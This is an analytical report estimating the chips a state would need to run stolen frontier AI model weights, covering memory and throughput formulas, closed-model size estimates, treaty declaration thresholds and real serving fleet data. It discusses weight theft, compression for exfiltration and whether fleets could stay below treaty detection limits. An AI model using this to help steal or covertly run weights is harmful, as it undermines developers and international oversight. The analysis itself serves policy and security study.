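# How much computing power a state would need to use a stolen frontier AI model at strategic scale

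## What a thief of model weights still needs

The weights of an AI model are the numbers that its developer adjusts during training until the model produces useful output. A large model has billions of them or more, and anyone with a copy can run the model without the developer's permission or knowledge. Some companies publish their weights, as Moonshot, in China, does with its Kimi models. Users can then run the model on their own hardware, where its maker can see little of what they do with it, according to the CBS News article *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*. OpenAI and Anthropic keep the weights of their leading models private, so their customers send requests to servers that the companies control and never receive a copy.

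A government that wanted to use a closed model for its own purposes could try to steal the weights. At the end of September 2026, the American congressman Ro Khanna wrote to five AI companies that a Chinese theft of advanced weights could erase the American lead in AI with a single click, as the Reuters journalist Alper reported in *Un responsable démocrate de premier plan demande aux entreprises spécialisées dans l'IA*. But the thief would still need machines to run the model, and a great many of them if a whole intelligence service or research programme used it. How many a state would need for cyber operations, military planning or automated AI research, and whether it could hide that many, are open questions.

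The *International AI Safety Report 2026* found no confirmed, publicly documented theft of model weights as of December 2025, and Alper wrote months later that few cases were known. Chinese firms have trained their own models on the outputs of American ones, according to OpenAI and Anthropic, but that does not involve taking the weights. RAND (2024), an American policy research organisation, counted at least one leak, and arguably two, in which a developer permanently lost control of one of the most capable models of its time.

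### What the theft saves and what it leaves to pay

According to RAND, the weights are worth stealing because they combine the expensive ingredients of training, namely computing power, training data and engineering refinements. Anyone who wants to rebuild the weights has to assemble all of these again, whereas a thief pays for a break-in. The computing for GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, took thousands of chip-years at a reported cost of $78 million, and the computing for Google's Gemini Ultra cost nearly $200 million. Those figures are dated, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* puts the cost of developing closed models at hundreds of millions of dollars.

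According to RAND, a thief who has the weights still needs two things. The first is the model's architecture, the design that determines how the weights fit together. This is a weak barrier because an engineer could memorize it, many employees need to know it, and a skilled thief might infer it from the weights. The second is computing power for inference, which means running the trained model to produce output.

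RAND treated inference as cheap, estimating its cost at less than half a cent per thousand tokens. A token is the unit of text that a model reads or writes, and four tokens make about three English words. That cost is close to nothing for a single user, but a state might want a lot of tokens. At half a cent per thousand, a trillion tokens cost $5 million, and sixteen days at a trillion tokens a day would cost more than the reported computing bill for training GPT-4. The price is from 2024 and should not be applied to a current model. A price per token also assumes that someone will rent out the chips, which a government running a stolen American model can't take for granted.

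Forethought's *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) makes this a general argument about theft. Developers had begun to get better answers by letting a model compute for longer on each task. If the computing spent on training stays flat while the computing spent on each task grows a hundredfold, a thief saves the fixed cost of training but faces a much larger cost to run the model. At anything like the scale of the leading commercial models, running it would cost far more than training it did. GovAI's *Inference Scaling and AI Governance*, another version of the essay, is more cautious and says that securing closed weights becomes only "somewhat" less important.

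The caution seems right, because the argument relies on the thief wanting to operate at commercial scale, which a state probably wouldn't. In an informal post, *Why Steal Model Weights?*, Banerjee points out that a country like Russia lacks the chips and economies of scale to compete with OpenAI on price, so selling access to a stolen model would generally make no money. The state would more likely keep the model for its own agencies, which could take far fewer chips than OpenAI uses.

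The thief lacks the developer's head start in hardware. The chips that train a frontier model can serve it afterwards, and Forethought cites an estimate by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, that they could run "millions" of copies at once. A state that steals a model instead of training it will not have built that cluster. The post *Scaling inference* argues that even after a successful theft, the country with more chips and electricity for inference might have the advantage.

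### Chips, memory and the H100-equivalent

Frontier models run on accelerators, chips built for the arithmetic of AI, such as Nvidia's graphics processing units (GPUs) and Google's TPUs. These chips differ in speed, so analysts convert them into H100-equivalents (H100e). One H100e is the capacity of one Nvidia H100, about 990 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers. That is three to ten times the capacity of most consumer PC hardware, according to the American nonprofit Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in the *Summary* (2026) of its draft treaty.

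Sources calculate H100 equivalents (H100e) in different ways. The full draft in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) multiplies a chip's operations per second, in trillions, by the bit length of the numbers it works on. An H100 performs 990 trillion 16-bit operations a second, so it scores 990 × 16 = 15,840, and any other chip's score divided by 15,840 is its value in H100e. *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026), from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware, compares chips by their 8-bit operations alone. An H100 performs 1,979 trillion of these a second. The two methods agree for the H100 because halving the length of the numbers doubles its speed.

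The treaty draft and Epoch AI's method give different counts for a chip that runs no faster with shorter numbers. A chip that performs 990 trillion operations a second at both 16 and 8 bits would count as one H100e under the treaty draft, based on its 16-bit speed, but as half an H100e under Epoch AI's method. Twenty such chips would therefore count as 20 H100e under the draft and 10 under Epoch AI's method. A factor of two is tolerable in a rough estimate of what a state needs, where other unknowns are larger, but it could decide whether a small cluster falls under a treaty.

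Neither method counts memory. Each accelerator has high-bandwidth memory (HBM), fast storage for the model's weights and the working data of every request in progress. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that HBM matters for training but argue that operations per second matter more. To run a stolen model, however, an operator first needs enough memory to load it. RAND put the weights of frontier models in the terabytes, more than the HBM of one H100 can hold, so the operator has to spread them over several chips. Two fleets with the same H100e can therefore differ in which models they can load.

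### From one instance to a day's work

"How much hardware does a stolen model need?" can mean at least three things, and the answers lie far apart.

The computing power a thief needs can mean the hardware to load one instance, a single set of the weights ready to run. This minimum requirement depends almost entirely on memory, and it makes the theft look easy to exploit.

It can also mean the hardware to run many agents at once. An agent is a session in which the model works on a task, with its own context and tools, such as a web browser or a command line. One running copy of the model can serve many sessions at once, so a thousand agents need far less than a thousand times the hardware of one. But each session takes up its own memory, and all of them share the speed of the same chips.

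Or it can mean the hardware to do enough work to matter to a state, and here a count of agents can mislead. A thousand agents that crawl along on overloaded chips may get less done in a day than a hundred quick ones. A better unit is the worker-day: the number of tokens a model needs to do what a human does in an eight-hour day, on tasks the model can do at all. The size of the fleet then follows from a short formula:

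fleet in H100e = (W × T) ÷ (r × u × 86,400)

W is the number of worker-days of output wanted per calendar day, T is the number of tokens in a worker-day, r is the number of tokens one H100e can process per second when busy, u is the share of the day the chips are busy, and 86,400 is the number of seconds in a day. Memory affects r by limiting how many sessions the chips can handle at once.

Because everything in the formula is proportional, an estimate of T that is ten times too low makes the estimated fleet ten times too small. T is hard to estimate because an operator can choose to use more computing on a task in the hope of a better result. Forethought reports that OpenAI demonstrated its o3 model using 10,000 times as much computing as its smallest reasoning model, o1-mini. Two states with the same weights could need quite different numbers of chips if one wants the best possible answers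 to a few hard problems and the other wants passable answers to very many easy ones.

Strategic scale is therefore best defined by output. A fleet reaches it, for a given purpose, when it completes about as much work per day as an organisation the state would otherwise have to staff with skilled people: a cyber unit, a planning staff or a research laboratory. A definition based on chip count would go out of date. Epoch AI values one of Nvidia's GB200 chips at 2.53 H100e, so a thousand chips could have less than half the capacity of a thousand bought two years later. Defining scale by output also distinguishes purposes that a chip count would treat alike. A cyber campaign might need a burst of work for a few weeks, and planners in a crisis might need answers within the hour, whereas research needs steady output over months or years. The definition is awkward to apply to tasks the model can't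 do, since no number of chips would produce a day's work on them.

### Treaties that count chips

A compute treaty with declaration thresholds would require states to register every cluster of AI chips above a certain size, which the MIRI draft sets at 16 H100e, and open it to monitoring. Under the mechanism described in MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause*, a coalition of states led by the United States and China would keep the register and monitor how the owners use their chips. No such treaty is in force, and Scher and colleagues concede that the political will for one does not yet exist. The United States and China agreed in September 2026 to hold a dialogue on AI and open a channel for reporting incidents, but these have no means of enforcement or verification, as War on the Rocks' *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?*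 (2026) notes, and do not amount to arms control. The two presidents later reached an understanding that humans must take part in military decisions made with AI, but it appeared in no written statement, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*.

Most proposals of this kind focus on training. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap*, an earlier draft that Andrea Miotti co-wrote, would mainly ban the development of AI systems above a set limit. Scher and colleagues say that their framework concentrates on preventing training and that controls on inference would have to be more invasive. In *The Inference Gap*, a 2026 conference presentation, Caparelli Piochi criticises "training-centric" governance in general for leaving out inference.

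A cap on training runs does not restrict someone who steals model weights, because the training has already happened, in another country and quite possibly within the law. A duty to register chips could still apply to the thief, because it covers the hardware whatever the owner runs on it. But it would catch him only if he needs more chips than the threshold, and the people who chose the threshold mainly considered how slowly an illegal training run would go with fewer chips.

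### Four fleet sizes and the evidence for them

Estimates of what a state needs, treaty thresholds and detection limits come in different units, so the table compares them using four fleet sizes of 16, 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000 H100 equivalents (H100e). The smallest is the threshold in the MIRI draft. Scher and colleagues put the price of 16 H100 chips at about $500,000 in 2025, and the table applies the same price per chip to the larger fleets, excluding buildings and electricity. It also compares each fleet with OpenAI's computing power, which Epoch AI estimates at about 1.74 million H100e at the end of 2025, with a plausible range of 1.25 to 2.19 million.

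| Fleet | Cost of H100 chips at the 2025 price | Number of GB200 chips with the same capacity (Epoch AI's count) | Share of OpenAI's fleet at the end of 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 H100e | $0.5 million | 6 to 7 | 0.001% |
| 1,000 H100e | $31 million | about 400 | 0.06% |
| 10,000 H100e | $310 million | about 4,000 | 0.6% |
| 100,000 H100e | $3.1 billion | about 40,000 | 6% |

Even the largest of these fleets is small compared with the world's stock of chips. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia alone had sold more than 13 million H100e by the end of 2025, so 100,000 would be less than one per cent of its sales. Enough chips exist for such a fleet, but acquiring them in secret may still be difficult.

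Seven kinds of evidence bear on where a state's needs would fall on this scale, and they differ in what they can establish:

- Hardware calculations give the minimum number of chips that can hold a model, and an upper limit on how fast those chips can run it.
- Data from real serving fleets show how much of that theoretical speed operators achieve with actual users and actual workloads.
- Cyber tests and incidents show how many agents and tokens an attack has taken, sometimes against targets softer than those a state would choose.
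- Records of military deployments show which planning work armed forces already give to models, though seldom how many chips stand behind it.
- Laboratory figures and forecasts indicate how much computing automated AI research might absorb, with the weakness that the figures come from the companies themselves and the forecasts depend on their assumptions.
- Treaty texts fix the size at which an owner would have to declare a cluster.
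- Detection studies estimate how large an undeclared fleet could grow before its buildings, its electricity use or its chip purchases gave it away.

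## Calculating the hardware for one instance and for many agents

A few published properties of a model and a chip are enough to calculate how many chips the model needs. Mistral Large 4, an open-weight model from the French company Mistral AI, is a convenient example because anyone can check the numbers. According to Mistral AI's *Mistral Large 4* (2026), it has 1.05 trillion parameters (weights) and accepts up to a million tokens of context. It is a mixture-of-experts model. Its layers contain many alternative blocks of weights, called experts, and a small routing component picks a few of them for each token. As a result, only 52 billion parameters, about 5% of the total, are active, meaning that they take part in processing a single token.

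The example runs on sixteen H100s, the declaration threshold in the MIRI draft. Each has 80 GB of high-bandwidth memory, for a total of 1,280 GB.

### Memory for the weights and for each agent

All the weights have to sit in memory, including the inactive ones, because the next token may need different experts. The space they take is:

memory for weights = total parameters × bytes per parameter

Each parameter takes one byte to store at 8-bit precision and half a byte at 4-bit. Mistral Large 4 therefore needs 1,050 GB at 8-bit, or fourteen H100s, and 525 GB at 4-bit, or seven H100s. Deployment advice for its smaller predecessor is consistent with this calculation. *Mistral Large 3 675B Instruct 2512*, a guide from the makers of the widely used serving program vLLM, recommends eight H200s, which are H100s with more memory, for the 8-bit version. Eight ordinary H100s have 640 GB, slightly too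 little for 675 billion one-byte parameters.

Whatever memory the weights leave free can hold the KV cache. As a model works through a text, it stores intermediate results for every token so that it needn't compute them again for each new word. Every agent has its own text and so needs its own cache:

cache per agent = cache bytes per token × tokens of context

Mistral AI does not give the cache size for Large 4. Microsoft Azure's *Mistral-Large-3* says that the predecessor uses multi-head latent attention, which compresses the cache. Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 uses it too, and Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) calculates that Kimi's cache takes about 35 KB per token. The table below uses that figure as a guess for Mistral Large 4. It also takes its context lengths from Epoch AI, with 25,000 tokens for a typical coding agent's request and 128,000 for a long session.

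| Context per agent | Cache per agent | Agents on 16 H100s, 8-bit weights (230 GB free) | Agents on 16 H100s, 4-bit weights (755 GB free) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8,000 tokens | 0.28 GB | 821 | 2,696 |
| 25,000 tokens | 0.88 GB | 262 | 862 |
| 128,000 tokens | 4.5 GB | 51 | 168 |
| 1,000,000 tokens | 35 GB | 6 | 21 |

Halving the size of the weights, from 8-bit to 4-bit, more than triples the number of agents, because at 8-bit the weights fill most of the memory. These agent counts are upper limits. If the serving software reserves a tenth of the memory, the free space drops from 230 GB to 102 GB at 8-bit, but only from 755 GB to 627 GB at 4-bit.

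The cache figure could be badly wrong for a closed model, whose design nobody outside the company knows. Meta's Llama 3 405B, from 2024, stores 2,048 numbers for each token in each of its 126 layers, which comes to about 258 KB per token at 8-bit precision. At that rate, 755 GB would hold 117 agents at 25,000 tokens each instead of 862.

### Reading a prompt

The chips process all the tokens of a new prompt in parallel, so the speed of their arithmetic usually sets the pace. Each active parameter takes one multiplication and one addition per token:

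operations to read a prompt ≈ 2 × active parameters × tokens

For Mistral Large 4, that is 104 billion operations per token, or 2.6 quadrillion for a 25,000-token prompt. Sixteen H100s can in theory perform about 32 quadrillion 8-bit operations a second, but no real system reaches that rate. Epoch AI fitted its formulas to 111 benchmark runs of Kimi K2.5, which appears to share K2.6's architecture, and found that the chips reached about 65% of their stated arithmetic speed. At that rate, the sixteen H100s would process the prompt in 0.13 seconds.

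The rule of two operations per parameter leaves out attention, the step in which the model relates each token to the ones before it. This work grows with the square of the prompt's length. If Mistral Large 4 has the same attention layout as Kimi, Epoch AI's formula gives a longer time of about 0.19 seconds for 25,000 tokens, and at 128,000 tokens attention takes more than twice as much arithmetic as the weights.

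Closed models seem to differ a good deal in how they handle long prompts. Epoch AI has also timed how long OpenAI's and Anthropic's models take to begin an answer. The delay for two GPT-5.6 models grew faster than the length of the prompt, while the Claude models behaved very differently. OpenAI charges double for input once a request passes 272,000 tokens, whereas Anthropic's price per token stays the same. Prices are only a hint about costs, but a thief whose agents worked through very long documents might find one company's model cheaper to run than another's of equal size.

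### Writing the output

Output is slower because the model produces it one token at a time, and the chips have to fetch the weights from memory again for each one. *Memory bandwidth constraints imply economies of scale in AI inference* gives an example with twenty H100s and a model of 1.6 trillion parameters, all of them active. Together the chips can read 60 TB of memory a second, so fetching the 1.6 TB of weights takes 27 milliseconds. The arithmetic for one token takes about 0.05 milliseconds, so with a single user the chips spend 99.8% of the time waiting for data.

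An operator can use that idle time by serving many agents together. The chips fetch the weights once per step and produce one token for every agent, so the agents share the cost of the fetch. They can't share the caches, since each agent has its own. This gives the time for one step:

time per step = fixed delay + (weights read + agents × cache per agent) ÷ usable bandwidth

Epoch AI used the same benchmark runs to estimate a fixed delay of 5 milliseconds and a usable bandwidth of 30% of the stated figure. The bandwidth estimate is this low partly because it includes the time chips spend passing data to each other. Sixteen H100s with a stated bandwidth of 3 TB a second each therefore have a combined usable bandwidth of 14.4 TB a second. The next table applies these estimates to Mistral Large 4 with 4-bit weights and 25,000 tokens of context per agent.

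| Agents running at once | Memory read per step | Time per step | Tokens per second, each agent | Tokens per second, all agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 27 GB | 7 ms | 146 | 146 |
| 100 | 613 GB | 48 ms | 21 | 2,100 |
| 400 | 875 GB | 66 ms | 15 | 6,100 |
| 862 | 1,280 GB | 94 ms | 10.7 | 9,200 |

A single agent runs fast because the chips read only the 5% of the weights that are active for each token. Above roughly a hundred agents, the tokens together use nearly every expert, so the chips have to read all 525 GB of weights at each step. Each additional agent then adds its own cache to the data the chips must read, which slows down all the others, though total output keeps rising.

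Once the memory is full, the chips read all 1,280 GB at each step, whether the memory holds 168 long contexts or 2,696 short ones. Each agent generates about 10.7 tokens a second in either case. Longer contexts leave room for fewer agents, which lowers total output. At 128,000 tokens of context per agent, the same sixteen chips generate only about 1,800 tokens a second.

Operators can increase this speed with speculative decoding, in which a small draft model guesses the next few tokens and the large model checks them all in one step. Epoch AI estimates that this about triples writing speed, which would bring a full instance to 32 tokens a second per agent. Customers of commercial services get similar speeds. *GPT-6 Astra*, from the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis, lists 37 tokens a second for OpenAI's leading model.

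The speed estimate also has to be lowered because the H100 has no circuits for 4-bit arithmetic. vLLM's substitute method saves memory but only matches the speed of 8-bit weights. If the 4-bit weights take as long to fetch as 8-bit ones, the full instance slows from 10.7 to 7.7 tokens a second per agent, and from 9,200 to 6,600 in total.

### Fast agents or many agents

Cutting the number of agents from 862 to 100 makes each agent about twice as fast, but total output falls by more than three quarters, so each token uses more than four times as much chip time. AI companies offer customers this tradeoff. SemiAnalysis' *The Coding Assistant Breakdown* quotes the typical offer as "2.5x faster for 6x the price" and lists smaller batches (fewer requests served together) among the ways to provide it.

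Adding chips to a single instance helps less than one might expect. *Inference economics of language models* (Erdil, 2025) models the trade-off between speed and cost per token, accounting for arithmetic, memory and the network between chips, and searches for the best arrangement at each price. Epoch AI's summary, also titled *Inference Economics of Language Models*, reports that the shortest achievable delay grows with the square root of model size and shrinks with the cube root of memory bandwidth. So a model four times as large has about half the top speed, and doubling its speed through memory bandwidth alone would take eight times as much.

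Agents that search old software for flaws could run overnight at ten tokens a second without the slow speed mattering much. Planners in a crisis would need faster answers, so they would have to run fewer agents on each chip and use more chips than the total output suggests.

### New text and cached text

The speeds above assume that the chips use almost no computing power to process input, but agents read far more than they write. In Artificial Analysis's main set of tests, GPT-6 Astra read 1.68 billion tokens and wrote 54 million, a ratio of 31 to 1.

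Most of that input is usually text the model has already processed, because an agent repeatedly calls a tool, adds the result to its context and continues. Suppose it takes fifty steps and each adds 2,000 tokens, for a final context of 100,000 tokens. The chips process 2.55 million tokens if they reprocess the whole context at every step, but only the 100,000 new ones, about a twenty-fifth as many, if they keep the cache.

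The saving can change which resource limits the instance's output. A server can process new prompts with spare arithmetic capacity while it generates text, so its output depends on whether arithmetic capacity or memory bandwidth runs out first. For requests of 25,000 input tokens and 1,000 output tokens on the sixteen H100s, arithmetic capacity limits output to about 5,000 tokens a second if all the input is new. If nine tenths of the input is cached, arithmetic capacity would allow nearly 30,000 tokens a second, but memory bandwidth again limits output to 9,200.

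Prices reflect this. Mistral AI charges $0.70 per million tokens of new input and $0.07 for cached input, and OpenAI gives the same 90% discount on GPT-6 Astra. However, cached text still occupies the operator's memory while the agent waits for a tool, and the chips read it for every token the agent writes.

### A model of 10 trillion parameters

A model ten times the size of Mistral Large 4 would have 10 trillion parameters. At 4-bit, these take 5,000 GB, nearly four times what a small cluster of sixteen H100s can hold. The weights alone need 63 chips, but H100s usually come in servers of eight, so the smallest practical number is 64. That leaves 120 GB for caches.

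A larger model generally has more layers to store results for, so we assume a cache of 100 KB per token, about three times Kimi's. An agent with 25,000 tokens of context then needs 2.5 GB, and the 64 chips can serve 48 agents. With 128 chips, 5,240 GB is free, enough for 2,096 agents. Doubling the hardware multiplies the number of agents by more than forty because all the added memory is available for caches. A state with barely enough chips to load such a model could therefore run very few agents per chip.

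The 128 chips generate about 22,000 tokens a second, or 175 per chip, compared with 574 per chip for Mistral Large 4. The calculation overstates their speed because it treats sixteen servers as one machine, although the links between servers are slower than those inside them. This is less of a problem with newer hardware, since a rack of 72 GB200 chips has 13.4 TB of memory on one fast network and could hold the model with 8.4 TB to spare.

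Reading input slows down more than writing output. If 5% of the parameters are again active, each new token takes about a trillion operations, ten times as many as for Mistral Large 4. With 25 tokens of entirely new input for every token of output, the 128 chips would produce only about 6,300 output tokens a second.

### From one instance to a fleet

The number of chips for a given number of agents is:

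fleet = agents × tokens per second per agent ÷ tokens per second per accelerator

10,000 agents running Mistral Large 4 at 10.7 tokens a second each would generate 107,000 tokens a second. At 574 tokens a second per chip, that takes about 186 H100s. If all the input is new text, the output per chip falls to about 310 tokens a second and the number of chips rises to 345. The 10-trillion-parameter model would need about 610 chips with well-cached input.

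The next table shows how many agents each reference fleet could run, assuming 4-bit weights, full memory, mostly cached input and no speculative decoding.

| Fleet of H100s | Mistral Large 4, 25,000 tokens each | Mistral Large 4, 128,000 tokens each | 10-trillion model, 25,000 tokens each | 10-trillion model, 128,000 tokens each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 862 | 168 | does not fit | does not fit |
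| 1,000 | 53,000 | 10,000 | 15,000 | 2,900 |
| 10,000 | 540,000 | 105,000 | 160,000 | 32,000 |
| 100,000 | 5.4 million | 1.1 million | 1.6 million | 320,000 |

The method can be roughly checked against Epoch AI's estimate that a rack of 72 GB200s running Kimi K2.6 produces about 400,000 output tokens a second on requests with 8,000 tokens of new input, or about 2,200 per H100e. The method gives about 1,140 per H100 for Mistral Large 4 on the same requests. Kimi's higher figure makes sense because the GB200 can do 4-bit arithmetic at double speed and Kimi has only 32 billion active parameters.

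The conversion to H100e works well for the GB200, whose memory and bandwidth have grown roughly in step with its arithmetic speed. It would understate the usefulness of a chip with plenty of fast memory but weak arithmetic, which would count for few H100e but could still generate tokens quickly if most of the input was cached.

### How large the closed models are

A thief would want a model like GPT-5.5 or its successors more than an open one, but the developers of these models don't publish their sizes. OpenAI has not disclosed the parameter count of its newest model, according to Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra (Max) Intelligence, Performance & Price Analysis*. Epoch AI's earlier newsletter, *Frontier language models have become much smaller*, estimated about 200 billion parameters for GPT-4o and 400 billion for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The 2026 estimates are several times higher.

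Li (2026), in *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, estimates a model's size from its answers to factual questions. A model can't work out the founding year of an obscure museum by reasoning, so it has to store that fact in its weights, and each parameter can hold only a few bits. Li tested open models of known size on 1,400 questions of increasing obscurity and found that every tenfold increase in parameters added about 16 percentage points to the score. This relationship gives a closed model's probable size from its score. The current version of the paper estimates that GPT-5.5 has 4.7 trillion parameters, with a 90% range of 1.5 to 15.1 trillion, and that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 has 3.5 trillion, with a range of 1.1 to 11.2 trillion.

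Even those wide ranges may be too narrow. The first version of the paper estimated 9.7 trillion parameters for GPT-5.5. Benjamin and Lawrence reran the code and found that it rounded negative scores up to zero, which raised small models' scores, and that about a tenth of the questions were ambiguous or had wrong reference answers. Correcting both problems reduced the estimate for GPT-5.5 to about 1.5 trillion and put Claude Opus 4.7 at 1.1 trillion. They argue that an estimate this sensitive to the scoring rules deserves little trust, and they don't claim that the corrected figures are the true sizes. Li has since cleaned the questions and dropped the penalty for wrong answers, but the largest estimates are still extrapolations, because only two of the open models used for the fit have more than a trillion parameters.

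Refusals also distort the results. With reasoning before answering disabled, Li's figures for the Claude Opus series fall from 1.3 trillion for version 4.6 to 236 billion for version 4.8. Li attributes the drop to the later models refusing more often and treats such figures as lower bounds.

One outside check on Li's estimates comes from Elon Musk, who has said that Grok-3 and Grok-4 are based on a model of 3 trillion parameters and that Grok-5 has 6 trillion, according to The Memo's *Special edition* (2026). Li's estimates for Grok-3 and Grok-4 are 2.1 and 2.0 trillion, about a third below Musk's figure, which is still well within the stated range. This is decent evidence that the method gets the order of magnitude right. A range of 1 to 10 trillion parameters seems a fair working assumption for the best closed models of 2026, though larger models can't be ruled out.

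| Total parameters | Where the figure comes from | H100s for 4-bit weights alone | H100s for weights and an equal amount of cache |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.05 trillion | Mistral Large 4, published | 7 | 14 |
| 1.5 trillion | GPT-5.5, Benjamin and Lawrence | 10 | 19 |
| 3 trillion | Grok-4, Musk | 19 | 38 |
| 4.7 trillion | GPT-5.5, Li | 30 | 59 |
| 10 trillion | Worked example above | 63 | 125 |
| 15.1 trillion | GPT-5.5, top of Li's range | 95 | 189 |

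Sixteen H100s can hold at most 2.56 trillion parameters at 4-bit precision, which leaves no memory for any agent. Whether a cluster at the MIRI threshold could run GPT-5.5 therefore depends on which estimate is right. A fleet of 1,000 or more can hold every model in the table, so the uncertainty only changes how many agents it can serve.

Li's method provides little information about active parameters, which determine how much computation a model needs to process its input. Among the open mixture-of-experts models, total parameters predicted the scores much better than active parameters did. Two closed models with the same estimated size could therefore differ several-fold in the computation they need for each new token.

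### What 4-bit weights cost in quality

Most of these calculations assume that the weights are rounded to 4 bits, which could make the model worse. For Mistral Large 3, the loss seems small on ordinary work. Mistral AI's *Mistral Large 3 675B Instruct 2512-NVFP4*, the description that accompanies the 4-bit version, says this version performs about as well as the 8-bit one, with a minor loss on images. But the company saw performance drop above 64,000 tokens of context, and it recommends the 8-bit weights for contexts that long.

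Agents spend much of their time working with long contexts, so a state may have to choose between more agents and more reliable ones. On sixteen H100s, with 128,000 tokens of context per agent, switching Mistral Large 4 from 4-bit back to 8-bit weights would cut the number of agents from 168 to 51. The evidence that 4-bit weights reduce reliability comes from one model family, and a developer that trains its model to work with 4-bit weights from the start may avoid much of the loss.

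Thieves might compress the weights to get them out of a data centre faster, but this would not necessarily reduce the hardware needed to run the model. Brown, Rivera and colleagues (2026) explain in *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* that such methods achieve their small sizes by giving up the usual requirement that the compressed model run efficiently.

### What calculation can't settle

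The formulas apply to chips that are always busy and run software suited to them. Epoch AI's formulas overestimated the speed of the benchmark runs by a factor of five on average before it corrected them for real inefficiencies. The corrected values still come from benchmarks with a steady supply of requests. A state's engineers would be running an unfamiliar model, perhaps on a mixture of chips its developer never used, and their agents would spend part of the day waiting for tools or instructions.

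The number of tokens a job takes is even less certain. At 9,200 tokens a second, sixteen H100s would write almost 800 million tokens a day. Epoch AI estimates that Meta uses about a million output tokens per employee per day, and that the daily budget reported for some Apple engineers would buy 25 million from Kimi K2.6. Neither figure measures how many tokens it takes to replace a day of human work, but if it took a million, the sixteen chips would do the work of about 800 people, and if it took 25 million, about 32.

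## What real serving fleets deliver

In March 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek published one day's traffic on its serving fleet and the number of chips that handled it. The figures are dated because models and their uses have changed, but they come from real users, so they provide a check on the formulas.

### DeepSeek's fleet in 2025

DeepSeek ran two models of the same design, V3 and R1, on Nvidia H800s. The H800 is an export version of the H100 with the same arithmetic speed but slower links between chips, so it counts as one H100e. According to DeepSeek's text, reproduced in Atlas Cloud's *Cross-Node Expert Parallelism*, the company used an average of 226.75 eight-chip servers over one day, or 1,814 H100e, with a peak of 278 servers. At $2 an hour per chip, DeepSeek put the day's cost at $87,072.

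| | Whole fleet, one day | Per chip, one day (arithmetic) |
|---|---|---|
| Input tokens | 608 billion | 335 million |
| Input tokens already in the cache | 342 billion | 189 million |
| Output tokens | 168 billion | 93 million |

Each server processed about 73,700 input tokens a second or generated about 14,800 output tokens a second. These averages match the daily totals if about 95 servers processed prompts all day and 131 generated output. Averaged over the whole fleet, output was 1,072 tokens a second per chip. Each user received 20 to 22 tokens a second, so about 93,000 sessions were receiving output at any moment, or 51 per chip.

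DeepSeek V3 has 671 billion parameters, of which 37 billion are active, according to Aleph Alpha's *DeepSeek Inference Theoretical Model* (2025). With 8-bit weights on sixteen H100s, full memory, a cache as compact as Kimi's and DeepSeek's average context of about 5,000 tokens, the formulas in the previous section give 2,300 output tokens a second per chip. DeepSeek's real fleet produced a little under half of that, partly because its users got their text twice as fast as the formulas assume. Demand also rose and fell during the day, though DeepSeek limited the waste by moving servers to research and training at night. Halving the earlier estimates seems a reasonable correction for a fleet run by people who know their model well.

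The chips used only about 10% of their stated 8-bit arithmetic speed, assuming two operations per active parameter for each new input token and each output token.

### Agent workloads in the 2026 benchmarks

Agents put a much heavier load on memory than DeepSeek's users did in 2025. In *AgentX*, Quilici, Shan and Ibarra (2026) built a benchmark from 393 recorded sessions of their colleagues at SemiAnalysis using Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. The benchmark replays the sessions on different chips with the original timing, including the pauses and the bursts of short-lived helper agents. SemiAnalysis' *DeepSeek V4 Pro on AgentX* reports that when DeepSeek's newer V4 Pro model ran these sessions, the median request had 88,000 tokens of input and only 413 of output, and one request in ten had more than 272,000 tokens of input. The model had already processed over 95% of the input.

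V4 Pro has about 1.6 trillion parameters, 49 billion of them active. SemiAnalysis measured it on H200s at 2,497 tokens a second per chip, with about three sessions running at 153 tokens a second each. Three sessions at that speed can write at most 459 tokens a second, so the figure must include input tokens. The fairer comparison is therefore with the roughly 4,950 tokens a second per chip that DeepSeek's fleet read and wrote in 2025, not with the 1,072 that were output. SemiAnalysis's highest H200 figure in the same set of results is 5,534, with about nine sessions.

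Newer chips do far better. SemiAnalysis also lists a run on Nvidia's B200 with about 175 sessions. Its output per megawatt works out to roughly 42,000 tokens a second per chip. A B200 counts as a little over two H100e and an H200 as one, so the B200 handled more than three times as many tokens per H100e. The two runs weren't matched for speed per user, so the ratio is rough. But Quilici and colleagues also found that the H200 can't keep up at high volumes because it has too little high-bandwidth memory. The H100 has even less, so a state that collected H100s would get less agent work from them than its H100e count suggests.

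Memory made a difference even between two recent chips, the B200 and the B300, which has 50% more. A B300 server running 384 sessions had 91% of the input it needed in fast memory, while a B200 server running 196 sessions had only 73% and had to fetch much of the rest from slower memory.

Serving each user faster is also expensive on older hardware. In tests of DeepSeek R1 with short prompts, SemiAnalysis' *DeepSeek R1 · 每美元性能* gives a cost on H100s of $4.18 per million tokens at 68 tokens a second per user and $15.63 at 99. At its assumed rent of $1.30 an hour, each chip produces about 86 tokens a second at the slower speed and 23 at the faster one. Increasing the speed per user by about 46% therefore cut the chip's output by nearly three quarters.

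### Huawei's chips

A state under American export controls might have to run the model on Chinese chips. *DeepSeekV4 1.6T Day 0 to Day 43 Performance Over Time* (Shan, Quilici and Chen, 2026) reports that DeepSeek's V4 worked on Huawei's Ascend 950DT the day the model was released, and that part of DeepSeek's service has run on Huawei chips since then. The paper examines how the chip divides up its work but leaves a speed comparison with Nvidia's chips for a later article.

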